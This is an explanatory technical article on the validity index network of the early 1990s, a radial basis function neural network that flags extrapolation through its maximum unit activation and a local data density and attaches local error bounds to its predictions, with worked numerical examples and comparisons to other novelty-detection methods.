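# Neural networks that compute their own reliability: the self-assessing architectures of the 1990s and their error bounds

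## What does it mean for a network to report its own reliability, and who wanted it?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that a computer tunes until the function reproduces a set of examples. In the early 1990s several research groups gave such networks extra outputs that estimate how reliable each prediction is. Much of this work came from chemical engineering. *Using radial basis functions to approximate a function and its error bounds* (Leonard, Kramer and Ungar, 1992) presents the central design, the validity index network (VI net), as one that fits a function and also calculates confidence intervals for its own predictions.

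Chemical engineers had a practical reason to want networks that report their own reliability. A plant continuously records temperatures, flows and compositions, but the equations that connect them are often unknown or hard to solve. A network trained to reproduce the records can replace the equations, predicting a product concentration from a feed temperature and some recent history. But its prediction looks equally definite whether or not the records cover the input. If they cover feed temperatures from 370 K to 430 K, the network gives a concentration at 470 K to as many decimal places as at 400 K, even though it has no data above 430 K.

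Kramer, Leonard and Ungar's patent on the design, *Method and apparatus for pattern mapping system with self-reliability check*, describes a simulated reactor in which the effect of feed temperature on product concentration changes sign once the reactor passes 434 K. A controller that relied on a network trained only below that temperature would push the plant the wrong way above it.

### Two ways for a prediction to fail

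Kramer and colleagues trace unreliable predictions to two causes. One is extrapolation, or predicting where there is little or no training data. The other is poor local fit, where the training data cover the conditions but the network's function passes some distance from the measurements, or the measurements scatter widely.

Extrapolation in this sense includes more than values outside the recorded range. If operators always raise the pressure when they raise the temperature, the plant has never run with a hot reactor at low pressure, even though each value may be within its own recorded range. Checking each variable separately would miss this.

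Detecting the two failures also requires different information. Whether training data lie near a given input depends only on the inputs, so a network needs just one extrapolation signal, however many quantities it predicts. Accuracy can differ between predicted quantities (a network may fit temperature well and concentration badly), so each quantity needs its own accuracy estimate. A network with M ordinary outputs therefore needs M + 1 extra ones.

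Around 1990, people usually judged a network by a single figure, typically an average of its squared errors over a test set. Such a figure hides poor local fit. Suppose a network that predicts product purity is tested on 100 measurements. For the 90 taken during ordinary running, the root-mean-square error is 0.1 percentage points; for the 10 taken during start-up, it is 0.5. The root-mean-square error over all 100 is √((90 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.5²)/100), or about 0.18, which is nearly twice the error in ordinary running and just over a third of the error at start-up. If the test measurements come from the same records as the training data, the average also omits errors from extrapolation, because those records contain no measurements from conditions in which the plant has never run.

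The network therefore has to keep its records separately for each neighbourhood of the data, and someone must choose how large the neighbourhoods are. If they are too small, they hold too few measurements to estimate an error from, and the network constantly signals extrapolation. As they grow, local differences blur, and a single neighbourhood covering all the data gives only the global average. Kramer and colleagues admit that the choice looks somewhat arbitrary for networks in general. They built on a particular kind of network because it already has neighbourhoods.

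### Units that respond everywhere and units that respond locally

Training a network is a form of curve fitting. In an October talk, *Fault Detection & Diagnosis using Neural Network Approaches*, Kramer (1992) writes it as the least-squares problem of finding the weights that minimise the sum of (y − Net(x))² over K examples of inputs x and desired outputs y. Different kinds of network build the function Net(x) from different building blocks.

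The most common networks at the time used sigmoid units. Engineers usually called them backpropagation networks, after the procedure that adjusts their weights. Each unit forms a weighted sum u of its inputs and passes it through an S-shaped curve, f(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), which climbs from 0 ("off") to 1 ("on"). Points with the same u lie on a straight line if there are two inputs, on a plane if there are three, and on a hyperplane if there are more. The points where u = 0 form the boundary between off and on, and the unit stays on however far a point lies beyond it. For example, a unit with u = (T − 410)/5, where T is a temperature in kelvin, has the value 0.88 at 420 K and 0.98 at 430 K. At both 500 K and 1,000 K the value is 1.00 to two decimal places, so it doesn't show whether a temperature is one that a reactor could ever reach.

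A radial basis function (RBF) network uses units that respond only near a particular point. Unit h has a centre cₕ and a width σₕ, and its activation at an input x is

aₕ(x) = exp(−‖x − cₕ‖² / σₕ²),

where ‖x − cₕ‖ is the distance from the input to the centre. The activation is 1 at the centre, 0.37 at a distance of one width, 0.02 at two widths and about 0.0001 at three. Inputs with equal activation form a closed circle or sphere around the centre. The i-th output of the network is a weighted sum of the activations of all H units plus a constant, the bias:

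yᵢ(x) = w₁ᵢa₁(x) + w₂ᵢa₂(x) + … + w_Hᵢa_H(x) + bᵢ.

Suppose an RBF network has temperature as its only input and two units, with centres at 400 K and 420 K, widths of 20 K, weights of 3 and 5, and a bias of 1. At 405 K the activations are exp(−5²/20²) ≈ 0.94 and exp(−15²/20²) ≈ 0.57, and the output is 3 × 0.94 + 5 × 0.57 + 1 ≈ 6.7. At 500 K both activations are below one in a million, and the output is 1.0, the bias alone. The network thus extrapolates no better than a sigmoid network does, and nothing in the output marks the 1.0 as less reliable than the 6.7. The activations do reveal the difference, because they are almost zero at 500 K, and the VI net uses this to produce a warning.

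RBF networks had other attractions. Wettschereck and Dietterich compared them with sigmoid networks and wrote that they approximate smooth functions well, train quickly, and have centres that a person can read as prototypes, or typical cases.

### Training in three stages

Kramer and colleagues trained their RBF networks with a method that John Moody and Christian Darken published in 1989. The method sets the centres, widths and weights one after another.

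1. Clustering places the centres. The k-means algorithm starts from provisional positions, assigns every training input to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of the inputs assigned to it, and repeats until the centres stop moving.
2. Distances between centres set the widths. The width of a unit is the root-mean-square distance to its P nearest neighbours, where P is a number the designer chooses. With P = 2 and neighbours at distances 3 and 4, the width is √((9 + 16)/2) ≈ 3.5. A larger P makes neighbouring units overlap more and the function smoother.
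3. Linear least squares sets the weights. Once the centres and widths stay fixed, the output is a plain weighted sum of known quantities, so ordinary regression finds the best weights directly.

This is a slight variant of the original. According to John Platt, who worked on a related network, Moody and Darken set each width using only the nearest centre and found the output weights by gradient descent, which makes many small corrections.

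The order of the stages matters for reliability because the first two use only the training inputs, not the measured outputs. This places the units where the training data are, so low activation in every unit means that the input is far from those data. However, k-means does not account for the shape of the function. It may place many units in a crowded region where the output hardly changes and few in a thinly sampled one where it bends sharply.

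The number of units H and the overlap P still have to be chosen. A network with too few units cannot fit the function, and adding too many makes it fit the noise. Training error tends to fall as units are added, so it cannot show when there are too many, and Kramer and colleagues used cross-validation instead. They split the K training examples at random into S equal groups and trained S networks, each on all the groups but one. They then measured each network's error on the group it had not used, so that every example was tested on a network that had not seen it. They repeated this for many combinations of H and P and kept the combination with the lowest average squared error. Because k-means gives different answers from different starting positions, they then trained several networks of that structure on all the data and took the one with the smallest training error.

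Their rule of thumb was to leave out one example at a time (S = K) when there were fewer than 100 examples, and to use S = 10 for larger sets. For the simulated reactor, however, they left out one at a time even though they had 114 examples, training 115 networks for each of about 25 structures. At about ten seconds per network, this took about eight hours on a VAXstation 3100, a workstation of the period.

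The patent describes the cross-validated error as unbiased, which is not strictly true. Each network trains on slightly less data than the final one, which biases the estimate upward, and choosing the lowest of many estimates biases it downward. For self-assessment, the average matters less than the K individual errors, each of which is tied to a known input. The VI net stores these errors and uses them to build its error bounds.

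### What an error bound covers

An engineer who asks how wrong a prediction might be could mean two things. The first is how far the prediction may be from the true average output under the given conditions, and a confidence interval gives this range. The second is how far it may be from the next single measurement. This requires a prediction interval, which must also allow for measurement noise.

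The simplest case needs no network. Suppose an engineer measures the same quantity n times under the same conditions and finds a standard deviation s. The 95% confidence interval for the average is ± t·s/√n, and the 95% prediction interval for one further measurement is ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n). The factor t comes from Student's t distribution. It is near 2 for large n and rises for small n, to allow for the doubt about s itself. With s = 2 units:

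| Measurements n | t | Confidence interval | Prediction interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3.18 | ±3.2 | ±7.1 |
| 16 | 2.13 | ±1.1 | ±4.4 |
| 100 | 1.98 | ±0.4 | ±4.0 |

More data shrink the confidence interval towards zero, but the prediction interval levels off at about ±3.9, because the next measurement will still vary around the average, no matter how well the engineer knows it. The two terms under the root in the prediction formula represent two kinds of uncertainty. The 1 is for the noise variance, the spread of measurements around the true average, and the 1/n is for model uncertainty, the doubt about the average itself. At n = 16, the noise contributes 4 to the variance and the model uncertainty contributes 0.25.

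Model uncertainty in a network has sources beyond those captured by 1/n. A different clustering would have given a somewhat different function, and there may be no setting of the weights that matches the true function exactly. A residual, the difference between a measured value and the network's prediction, combines all of this model error with noise, and the two cannot be separated using a single residual.

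Kramer and colleagues showed both effects in a simulation. They generated 50 examples of a sine-shaped function on the interval from −1 to 1 and fitted a network with error bounds. In one version, the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.005 at the left end to 0.085 at the right, and the band around the network's output widened to the right. In another, the noise was the same everywhere but the examples thinned out to the left. The density they used would on average put about one of the 50 examples in the leftmost tenth of the interval and about nine in the rightmost. This time the band was wider on the left. An engineer who saw only a wide band could not tell whether to reduce the noise with a better instrument or fill a gap in the data with more experiments.

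In numerical analysis, "error bound" often means a limit that an error provably cannot exceed. In this literature it means a statistical interval, and about one new measurement in twenty should fall outside a 95% prediction interval even when the method's assumptions all hold, which they often don't. The calculation behind the VI net assumes independent, normally distributed residuals that average zero, which would require the network to have captured all the systematic variation in the data. Kramer and colleagues concede that this may not hold exactly, since nobody knows the true function. They claim only that the bounds indicated *relative* accuracy in the cases they examined, which is a much weaker claim than 95% coverage.

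### From fault diagnosis to the VI net

The idea grew out of a complaint about using neural networks for fault diagnosis, the task of deciding from sensor readings whether a plant is running normally or has one of several known faults. In a conference paper, *Classifying Process Behavior with Neural Networks*, Leonard and Kramer (1990) pointed out that backpropagation networks separate the training examples of different faults effectively, but that this does not make them the most plausible or robust classifiers. They published a fuller criticism in the journal *Computers & Chemical Engineering* the same year.

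Kramer's 1992 talk illustrates the problem with a toy plant that has two sensor readings, three classes (normal and two faults) and 30 training examples of each class. The sigmoid network tended to draw its boundaries close to the edge of a class, so a new example slightly beyond the old ones would fall on the wrong side. Its class regions also extended far past the data, because sigmoid units can stay active however far away a reading is. The network can therefore classify a reading unlike any in the records as a known fault.

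A crude warning signal already existed. With one output per class and enough data, a network's outputs approximate the class probabilities, which must add up to 1. Kramer treated a sum outside the range 0.9 to 1.1 as a sign of insufficient training data, but noted that a sum within the range proves nothing. This check is useless in RBF networks because their outputs tend to add up to 1 everywhere. The targets for each training example add up to 1, so a least-squares fit with a bias term makes the outputs add up to 1 at every input, however far it is from the training data. RBF networks had better class boundaries, but they needed a new warning signal.

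Barnard and Wessels (1992) disputed the diagnosis in *Extrapolation and interpolation in neural network classifiers*. They argued that interpolation and extrapolation are different tasks, and that the odd behaviour reflected a mismatch between application and technique, not a deficiency of the sigmoid network. This defence is fair, but it helps a plant operator very little. Someone still has to notice when an application has drifted from interpolation into extrapolation, and the network's ordinary output does not show when this happens.

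Leonard, Kramer and Ungar presented their answer, "A Neural Network Architecture that Computes Its Own Reliability", on 20–22 May 1991 at a symposium for the industrial partners of an MIT process-engineering laboratory. They applied for a patent on 20 September 1991, later let that application lapse and filed a continuation, and received the patent on 2 August 1994. In 1992, a four-page paper in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks* introduced the name "validity index network", and a second paper appeared in *Computers & Chemical Engineering*.

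By then the argument had reached practising engineers. Greg Stanley and Associates' *Neural Nets For Fault Diagnosis Model Errors Data Reconciliation ISA93 overheads* (1993) told them that RBF networks, unlike backpropagation networks, can warn at run time when they are extrapolating. A companion paper from the firm added that even predictions between training points are risky if the network has fitted a small, unrepresentative data set too closely. A Purdue thesis, *Robust fault diagnosis of process systems using neural networks with ellipsoidal units*, had the same aim but used stretched units instead of round ones. It tested whether they could detect novel situations as well as known faults in a model of an oil refinery's catalytic cracker.

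The demand extended beyond chemical plants. *Error Estimation by Series Association for Neural Network Systems* (1995) addresses fault diagnosis in nuclear power stations and uses a supplementary network to predict the main network's error. Pomerleau wanted a reliability estimate for networks that steer a vehicle. In *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (1992), he obtained one from sigmoid networks after all, by measuring how accurately a network could reconstruct its input from its internal representation.

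## How does the validity index network detect extrapolation?

Detecting extrapolation requires a rule that separates inputs covered by the training data from the rest. Statisticians already had several such rules in 1991. Kramer and colleagues considered three for the VI net and rejected all three because each puts a single boundary around the whole data set, so inputs in empty regions inside it count as covered.

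### One boundary around all the data

The simplest rule sets a lower and an upper limit on each input separately. It misses extrapolation when inputs vary together, as in the plant whose operators always raise the pressure with the temperature. Suppose both inputs are scaled to run from 0 to 1 and differ by less than 0.1 in every record. The records occupy a diagonal band that covers 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the square, but the rule also accepts any point in the other 81%.

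The Mahalanobis distance accounts for such correlations. It measures how far an input vector lies from the mean of the training data, giving less weight to directions in which the data vary more. For an input vector x, a mean m and a covariance matrix S, the distance is √((x − m)ᵀS⁻¹(x − m)). If two inputs each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.95, a point 1.5 above the mean on both has a distance of 1.5, while a point 1.5 above the mean on one and 1.5 below it on the other has a distance of 9.5. Separate limits on each input would treat the two points alike.

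But the distance is measured from a single mean, and Kramer and colleagues point out that it is strictly appropriate only for data with a multivariate normal distribution. It works particularly badly for skewed data and for data in several clusters. Suppose a reactor spends half its time near 380 K and half near 420 K, with a standard deviation of 2 K around each setting. The mean is 400 K and the overall standard deviation is about 20 K. An input of 400 K therefore has a distance of zero, so it looks like the safest input even though the reactor has never run there, while the routine setting of 420 K has a distance of about 1.

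The convex hull of the training data is the smallest convex shape that contains every training input. With two inputs, it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. The hull requires no assumption about the distribution, but it too can enclose empty regions. If a plant has run at every temperature when the pressure was low, and at every pressure when the temperature was low, its records form an L. The hull fills in the L to make a triangle, so it includes a point at 40% of the range on both inputs, even though that point is far from any record. In the reactor with two settings, the hull is the interval between the lowest and highest temperatures, so 400 K passes again. A single stray measurement can also stretch the hull over a large area.

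### Maximum activation

An RBF network already divides the data into small neighbourhoods, so it can check whether an input lies in any of them. The first measure in the VI net, Max-Act, is the largest activation among the H units:

Max-Act(x) = max aₕ(x), for h = 1, …, H.

Max-Act falls as an input moves away from the training data. Kramer and colleagues treat a value below 0.5 as a sign of extrapolation. They interpret Max-Act as the degree to which the input belongs to the space the units cover and 1 − Max-Act as the degree to which it belongs to the space outside, so the two are equal at 0.5.

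How far the covered space extends depends on the definition of the width σₕ. The patent uses exp(−‖x − cₕ‖²/σₕ²), without the factor of 2 that many textbooks put in front of σₕ². The activation therefore falls to 0.5 at a distance of σₕ√(ln 2), or 0.83 widths, from the centre. Under the textbook convention it falls to 0.5 at 1.18 widths, so anyone who copies the threshold into other software has to check which formula that software uses.

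Max-Act handles the reactor with two settings correctly if each setting has several units. With three units 1 K apart at each setting and an overlap of P = 2, the largest width is 1.6 K. At 400 K every centre is at least 12 widths away, so Max-Act is practically zero. The measure fails if each setting has only one unit, because the rule for choosing widths would give both units a width of 40 K, the distance between them, and Max-Act at 400 K would be exp(−20²/40²) = 0.78.

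The same thing happens in any network trained by this method. A unit's width is never smaller than the distance to its nearest neighbour, so the activation halfway between them is always at least 0.78, whether or not any data lie there. Max-Act can reveal a gap only if it is wide compared with the spacing of the units on either side. For units spaced evenly along a line with P = 2, the gap must be more than about 2.6 times the spacing.

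Kramer and colleagues had a different objection to Max-Act, because it shows whether there are data nearby but not how many. A unit's activation is 1 at its centre whether it has three training examples around it or three hundred. They therefore added a second measure based on data density.

### From activations to a data density

The calculation begins by counting the training examples that belong to each unit. The clustering stage assigned every example to one unit, but the density calculation counts each example partly in every unit, in proportion to its activation there:

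nₕ = aₕ(x₁) + aₕ(x₂) + … + aₕ(x_K).

Four training inputs at distances of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 widths from a unit's centre contribute 1, 0.78, 0.37 and 0.02 to its effective count, for a total of 2.17. Because only an input exactly at the centre counts in full, the units' effective counts need not add up to K, the number of training examples.

Next, the count becomes a density. Dividing nₕ by K gives a share of the data, and dividing again by the volume of the unit gives the share per unit of input space:

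ρₕ = nₕ / (K·Vₕ), with Vₕ = (√π·σₕ)ᴺ,

where N is the number of inputs. A unit has no sharp edge, so its volume Vₕ is the integral of its activation over the whole input space. With a width of 1, the volume is 1.77 for one input and 3.14 for two.

Finally, the network averages the unit densities at the input in question, using the activations as weights:

ρ(x) = (a₁ρ₁ + a₂ρ₂ + … + a_Hρ_H) / (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_H + 1 − max aₕ).

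Without the term 1 − max aₕ in the denominator, this would be an ordinary weighted average. Far from the data, all the activations are tiny, but one is still much larger than the others. The tiny values cancel, so an ordinary average would approach the density of the nearest unit, however distant it is. The extra term prevents this by acting as the activation of one more unit, which covers the space outside the others and has a density of zero. Far from the data, this term approaches 1 while the numerator approaches zero, so the density also approaches zero.

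The network needs only a few extra nodes to do this. Two summing nodes compute the sums in the formula, another node finds the largest activation, and a ratio node performs the division. The weights in these nodes come from statistics of the training data, so the original network needs no retraining and its predictions do not change.

### Two units worked through

For example, suppose a network has one input and two units, with centres at 0 and 2 and widths of 1. It is trained on 40 examples, and the effective counts are 20 for the unit at 0 and 5 for the unit at 2. Each unit has a volume of 1.77, so the unit densities are 20/(40 × 1.77) = 0.282 and 5/(40 × 1.77) = 0.071.

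At x = 1, halfway between the centres, both activations are exp(−1) = 0.368. The numerator is 0.368 × 0.282 + 0.368 × 0.071 = 0.130. The denominator is 0.368 + 0.368 + 1 − 0.368 = 1.368. The density is 0.130/1.368 = 0.095. The same calculation at other inputs gives:

| Input x | Activation of unit at 0 | Activation of unit at 2 | Max-Act | Density ρ(x) | Density scaled to 0–1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
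| 0 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.278 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.095 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.074 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Both measures are very low at x = 4. Without the term for the outside space, the density there would be 0.071, almost the same as at x = 2, the centre of the unit.

The two measures give conflicting results at x = 1. Max-Act is 0.37, below the threshold of 0.5, so the space between the units counts as a gap. But the density is higher there than at x = 2, the centre of a unit, because the busy unit at 0 has four times the effective count of its neighbour. Even at 37% activation, it adds more to the density than the sparse unit does at its own centre. A density threshold low enough to accept the examples around x = 2 will therefore also accept the gap. Max-Act, however, is 1.00 at both centres, so only the density separates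 the well-supported unit at 0 from the thinly supported one at 2. Kramer and colleagues consider density the more satisfactory measure, and it was the more precise of the two in their one-dimensional simulation. Their design still keeps both outputs, and this example shows one reason to do so.

(The widths of 1 are smaller than the training method would choose. With only two units, it would make both widths 2, and Max-Act would miss the gap too.)

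ρ(x) need not integrate to 1 over the input space, so it isn't strictly a probability density, although the patent calls it one. In this example, its integral is less than 25/40, the sum of the effective counts divided by K. This doesn't matter when the network only compares densities, but it means ρ(x) can't be read directly as a probability.

### Scaling and the threshold

A raw density is hard to interpret because its size depends on the units of measurement and especially on the number of inputs. Kramer and colleagues therefore divide it by the largest density in the input space, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. To find that maximum, they compute the density at each unit's centre and, for each pair of units, at the point on the line between their centres where the two activations are equal. This takes H(H + 1)/2 calculations for H units, or 120 for 15 units.

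They concede that this search can miss the true maximum of the density, but report that it comes close in practice. In the two-unit example, the search selects the density at x = 0, and the true maximum, at about x = −0.02, is less than 0.1% higher. They also claim, wrongly, that the sum of the activations always peaks at one of the searched points. If three heavily overlapping units form a triangle, the sum is largest in the middle. The mistake has little practical effect because an error in the maximum changes the scaled density and the threshold by the same factor, so the same inputs fall below the threshold.

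The threshold is the lowest density at any training input, so no training input falls below it. On the scaled measure, it was 0.55 in the one-dimensional simulation and 0.33 in the reactor simulation. If a new input comes from the same conditions as the K training inputs, each of the K + 1 inputs is about equally likely to have the lowest density. About one new input in K + 1 should therefore cause a false alarm, or one in 41 with 40 training examples. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because the units fit the training inputs more closely than new ones.

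This choice makes the threshold depend on the most isolated training example. If one of the two-unit network's 40 training examples lay at x = 3.5, the density there, about 0.007, would become the threshold, and every input from −1.9 to 3.5 would pass. An engineer who suspects a few bad records could instead set the threshold at the fifth percentile of the training densities, but one training example in twenty would then count as extrapolation.

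### Faults that form a cross

Kramer and colleagues tested the two measures on the toy plant from Kramer's talk. They generated the readings from the equation

x = x₀ + αp + ν,

where x₀ = (0, 0) is the normal state, p contains the sizes of the faults, each column of the matrix α gives the direction in which one fault moves the readings, and ν is noise. Only one fault occurs at a time. They drew its size from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.25 and put every example with a fault smaller than 0.05 in either direction into the normal class.

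Since a fault can be positive or negative, its examples lie along a line through the normal state, and the examples of two faults form a cross. The spaces between the arms contain no examples, but parts of them lie within each sensor's recorded range and inside the convex hull of the examples. A reading there might come from two simultaneous faults or from an unrecorded fault. A measure based on local neighbourhoods suits this task if the neighbourhoods are small enough to distinguish the arms from the spaces between them.

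They chose the number of units by cross-validation, using the share of misclassified examples. The best network had 15 units, but networks with 9 to 30 units made about the same number of errors. Their extrapolation boundaries differed much more. With 15 units, the boundaries at Max-Act = 0.5 and at the lowest training density (0.036) followed the shape of the data only coarsely. With 30 units, where the lowest training density was 0.013, they followed it better. The authors observed more generally that the reliability measures tend to improve as units are added, within the range of nearly optimal networks.

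Cross-validation selects the units that predict best, which may not be the ones that best describe the distribution of the inputs. When networks of several sizes predict about equally well, the larger ones are the better choice for detecting extrapolation. However, with 30 units, the 90 training examples (30 of each class) leave an average of only three per unit. The evidence is also thin, because Kramer and colleagues compared the boundaries on a plot, reported no rates of false or missed warnings, and did not test the network on a new kind of fault.

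In classification, the VI net's only reliability outputs are the extrapolation outputs. It provides no error bounds for classes, because the desired output is a probability and the residuals don't measure errors in that probability. They are calculated from training targets that are 1 if the example belongs to the class and 0 if it doesn't. If 70% of the examples with a certain reading come from fault A, the correct output for fault A is 0.7. The residual is 0.3 for the examples that come from fault A and −0.7 for the others, and its root-mean-square value is √(0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) = 0.46. An interval of two standard deviations around 0.7 would run from −0.2 to 1.6, even though the output is exactly right. The width of this interval only reflects how much the classes overlap, which the output of 0.7 already shows. If the engineer knew the true probability for every training example, the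 network could learn the probabilities as an ordinary function, and the error bounds would be meaningful.

The extrapolation outputs are especially important in classification because, far from the data, the class outputs reduce to their biases and the network assigns every reading to the class with the largest bias. Max-Act and the density can show that a reading is far from the data, provided that the inputs are real numbers with a meaningful distance between them.

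### A density model beside the network

The VI net gets its density estimate from its existing units, so the method depends on RBF networks. An engineer with a sigmoid network can instead fit a separate model to the density of the training inputs and check it before using a prediction. Bishop (1994) developed this approach in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. He argued that industry was slow to adopt neural networks largely because it was hard to show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. He examined how an input's novelty relates to the output's reliability, and tested a quantitative measure of novelty on a network for monitoring oil flow in multiphase pipelines, which carry liquids and gas together.

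The usual training criterion gives a reason to expect larger errors where training data are sparse. With plenty of data, minimising the squared error amounts to minimising the squared distance between the network's function and the true average output, weighted at each input by the density of the training inputs. An error of 1 in a region that holds 1% of the data therefore adds about as much to the criterion as an error of 0.1 everywhere else. Training can thus leave large errors in sparse regions, but low density doesn't guarantee that they are there. A network may happen to extrapolate well, and it may predict badly in a dense region if the measurements are noisy. Both the VI net and a separate density model can also give a needless warning when an input that has no influence on the output takes an unusual value.

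*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) credits Bishop with first proposing density models for detecting such inputs, by setting a lower threshold on the log density, which is equivalent to setting one on the density itself. This credit needs some qualification, because the VI net's 1991 patent application already described comparing an estimated density with a threshold. However, the VI net built its density index from a predictor's units, whereas Bishop's approach works alongside any network. The 2020 paper also suggests that Bishop's early success may have depended on a small number of input features.

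A separate model also lets the engineer choose neighbourhoods that describe the inputs well, regardless of how well they predict the output, as the fault classification test illustrates. But the engineer must then fit and maintain a second model, and its neighbourhoods may not match those the predicting network uses.

Whichever density model is used, someone must still decide how low a density should trigger a warning. Smyth (1993), in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, combined an input density model with a fault classifier and used Bayes' rule to allow for data from classes absent from the training set. The engineer estimates how often such data occur. Suppose that 2% of readings come from unknown faults and that these readings have a density of 0.1 everywhere. Where the known classes also have a density of 0.1, the probability of an unknown fault is still 2%. Where the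 known density is only 0.001, the probability is 0.02 × 0.1/(0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.001), or 67%. Instead of a warning, the operator gets a probability to weigh against the cost of a shutdown, but that probability depends on the guess about unknown faults, as the warning depended on the threshold.

*A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection* presents a method intended to reduce the number of thresholds chosen by hand. The method models a system's normal states with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped densities, and adds components during training. The same threshold determines whether a training example or a new input is novel. The paper demonstrates the method on a problem in medical signal processing.

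Parzen windows are a much older way to estimate a density. They place a small bell-shaped curve on every training input and average the curves. This avoids clustering, but it requires storing all K training inputs and calculating K distances for each prediction (90 in the fault classification test). The VI net needs only the 15 or 30 activations it has already computed. Both methods are sensitive to the size of the neighbourhoods. Narrow windows produce a spike at every example, and wide ones assign density to the gaps between examples. Kramer and colleagues likened the effect of changing the number of units to that of changing the window width.

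Wedding and Cios worked on a reliability measure for RBF networks called a certainty factor. In 1996 they used it in forecasting time series with an RBF network combined with a Box-Jenkins model, a standard statistical forecasting method. *Certainty factors versus Parzen windows as reliability measures in RBF networks* (Wedding and Cios, 1998) compares the two measures. The term "certainty factor" comes from expert systems such as MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s. In these systems, two pieces of evidence that support the same conclusion, with factors c₁ and c₂, combine to give c₁ + c₂(1 − c₁). For the two activations of 0.37 at x = 1 in the worked example, this rule would give 0.37 + 0.37 × 0.63 = 0.60. An engineer who kept the threshold of 0.5 would accept this input, even though it lies in the gap that Max-Act detects, because the rule treats two distant units as independent evidence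 that the input is familiar.

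## How does it attach an error bound to each output?

A prediction may be poor even where the training data is dense. The VI net estimates a prediction's error from the residuals of nearby training examples. Kramer and colleagues treat the residuals around each unit as a small sample and calculate an interval from them with the textbook formulas for repeated measurements. The error bound at an input is an average of these intervals, weighted toward the units that respond most strongly.

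### Residuals of left-out examples

The residuals come from the examples left out during the cross-validation that selected the network's structure. With K examples and M outputs, each structure tried produces K × M residuals, and the VI net keeps those of the selected structure.

Residuals from the final network's own training data would be too small, because a least-squares fit follows part of the noise. For example, a network with 8 units has 9 output weights, including the bias. Suppose it is trained on 50 measurements with a noise standard deviation of 0.03. If the centres stay fixed and the network can match the true function, it fits about 9/50 of the noise variance. The training residuals then have a standard deviation of about 0.03 × √(41/50), or 0.027. The residuals for left-out examples have a standard deviation of about 0.03/√(41/50), or 0.033, which is larger than the noise because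 it includes the error in the fitted function. Predictions of new measurements will contain that error too.

The VI net takes its stored residuals from up to K other networks, each with its own clustering, and attaches them to the units of the final network. The residuals therefore measure how well networks of this structure predict in a neighbourhood, which differs slightly from how well the final network predicts there. But they also reflect some of the variation that a different clustering would cause.

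Kramer and colleagues define the stored error as an absolute value, so it has no sign. The stored values around a unit with errors of 0.2 would be the same whether its predictions scattered evenly around the measurements or were all 0.2 too low.

### A limit for each unit

The next step gives every unit h a residual variance for every output i. An example counts in proportion to its activation in the unit, just as it did in the effective count nₕ that the density calculation uses. Write Eᵢₖ for the residual of example k on output i. With the usual divisor for a sample variance, the calculation is

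sₕᵢ² = [aₕ(x₁)Eᵢ₁² + aₕ(x₂)Eᵢ₂² + … + aₕ(x_K)Eᵢ_K²] / (nₕ − 1).

In the earlier example, the unit's training inputs lie at distances of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 widths, and their activations of 1, 0.78, 0.37 and 0.018 add up to an effective count of 2.17. If their residuals are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 1.0, the weighted sum of squares is 0.010 + 0.031 + 0.004 + 0.018 = 0.063, the variance is 0.063/1.17 = 0.054, and s is 0.23. The example two widths away has a weight of only 0.018, but it contributes more than a quarter of the variance because its residual is large. A badly fitted region can therefore widen the error bounds in neighbouring regions.

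The variance then becomes a 95% limit, meaning the half-width of a 95% interval. There are two versions:

- for the average output, CLₕᵢ = t·sₕᵢ/√nₕ
- for a single measurement, CL′ₕᵢ = t·sₕᵢ·√(1 + 1/nₕ)

The effective count replaces the number of measurements, so Student's t has nₕ − 1 degrees of freedom. Printed tables list t only for whole numbers of degrees of freedom, and an effective count is rarely whole, so Kramer and colleagues fitted a polynomial to t as a function of 1/(nₕ − 1) and used it to calculate the values in between.

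They call both versions a "confidence limit", although the single-measurement version is a prediction interval. The bands in their published figures show the single-measurement version. Anyone who reads these bands as the uncertainty of the fitted curve will overestimate it, because the interval for the average is narrower by a factor of √(nₕ + 1), or about 4.6 for a unit with an effective count of 20.

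In the two-unit example from the density calculation, the unit at 0 has an effective count of 20 and the unit at 2 has an effective count of 5. Let their residual standard deviations be 0.1 and 0.3. The values of t are 2.09 for 19 degrees of freedom and 2.78 for 4. The single-measurement limits are

- at 0: 2.09 × 0.1 × √(1 + 1/20) = 0.21
- at 2: 2.78 × 0.3 × √(1 + 1/5) = 0.91

The residuals around the unit at 2 are three times as large as those around the other unit, but its limit is more than four times as wide because five examples give a poorer estimate of the spread than twenty do. The limits for the average output are 0.37 at this unit and 0.05 at the other.

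### Units with few examples

The limits grow very quickly when the effective count is small. Expressed as multiples of the residual standard deviation s, they are:

| Effective count nₕ | t | Limit for the average | Limit for one measurement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 12.71 | 9.0 s | 15.6 s |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.5 s | 5.0 s |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.2 s | 3.0 s |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.7 s | 2.4 s |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.5 s | 2.1 s |

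The unit with four training inputs has only 1.17 degrees of freedom, for which t is about 9. Its single-measurement limit is therefore about ±2.6, although three of its four residuals are 0.2 or less. So wide a limit is reasonable, because two or three examples give little information about a spread, but it is of little use to an operator. If the effective count falls to 1 or less, no degrees of freedom remain and the formula gives no limit.

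Adding units can widen the limit, which conflicts with the advice to prefer larger networks for detecting extrapolation. If 50 examples are spread evenly over an interval and the network has 8 evenly spaced units with an overlap of P = 2, each unit away from the ends has an effective count of about 11. With 30 units, the count falls to about 3, and the limit is more than twice as wide for the same residual spread.

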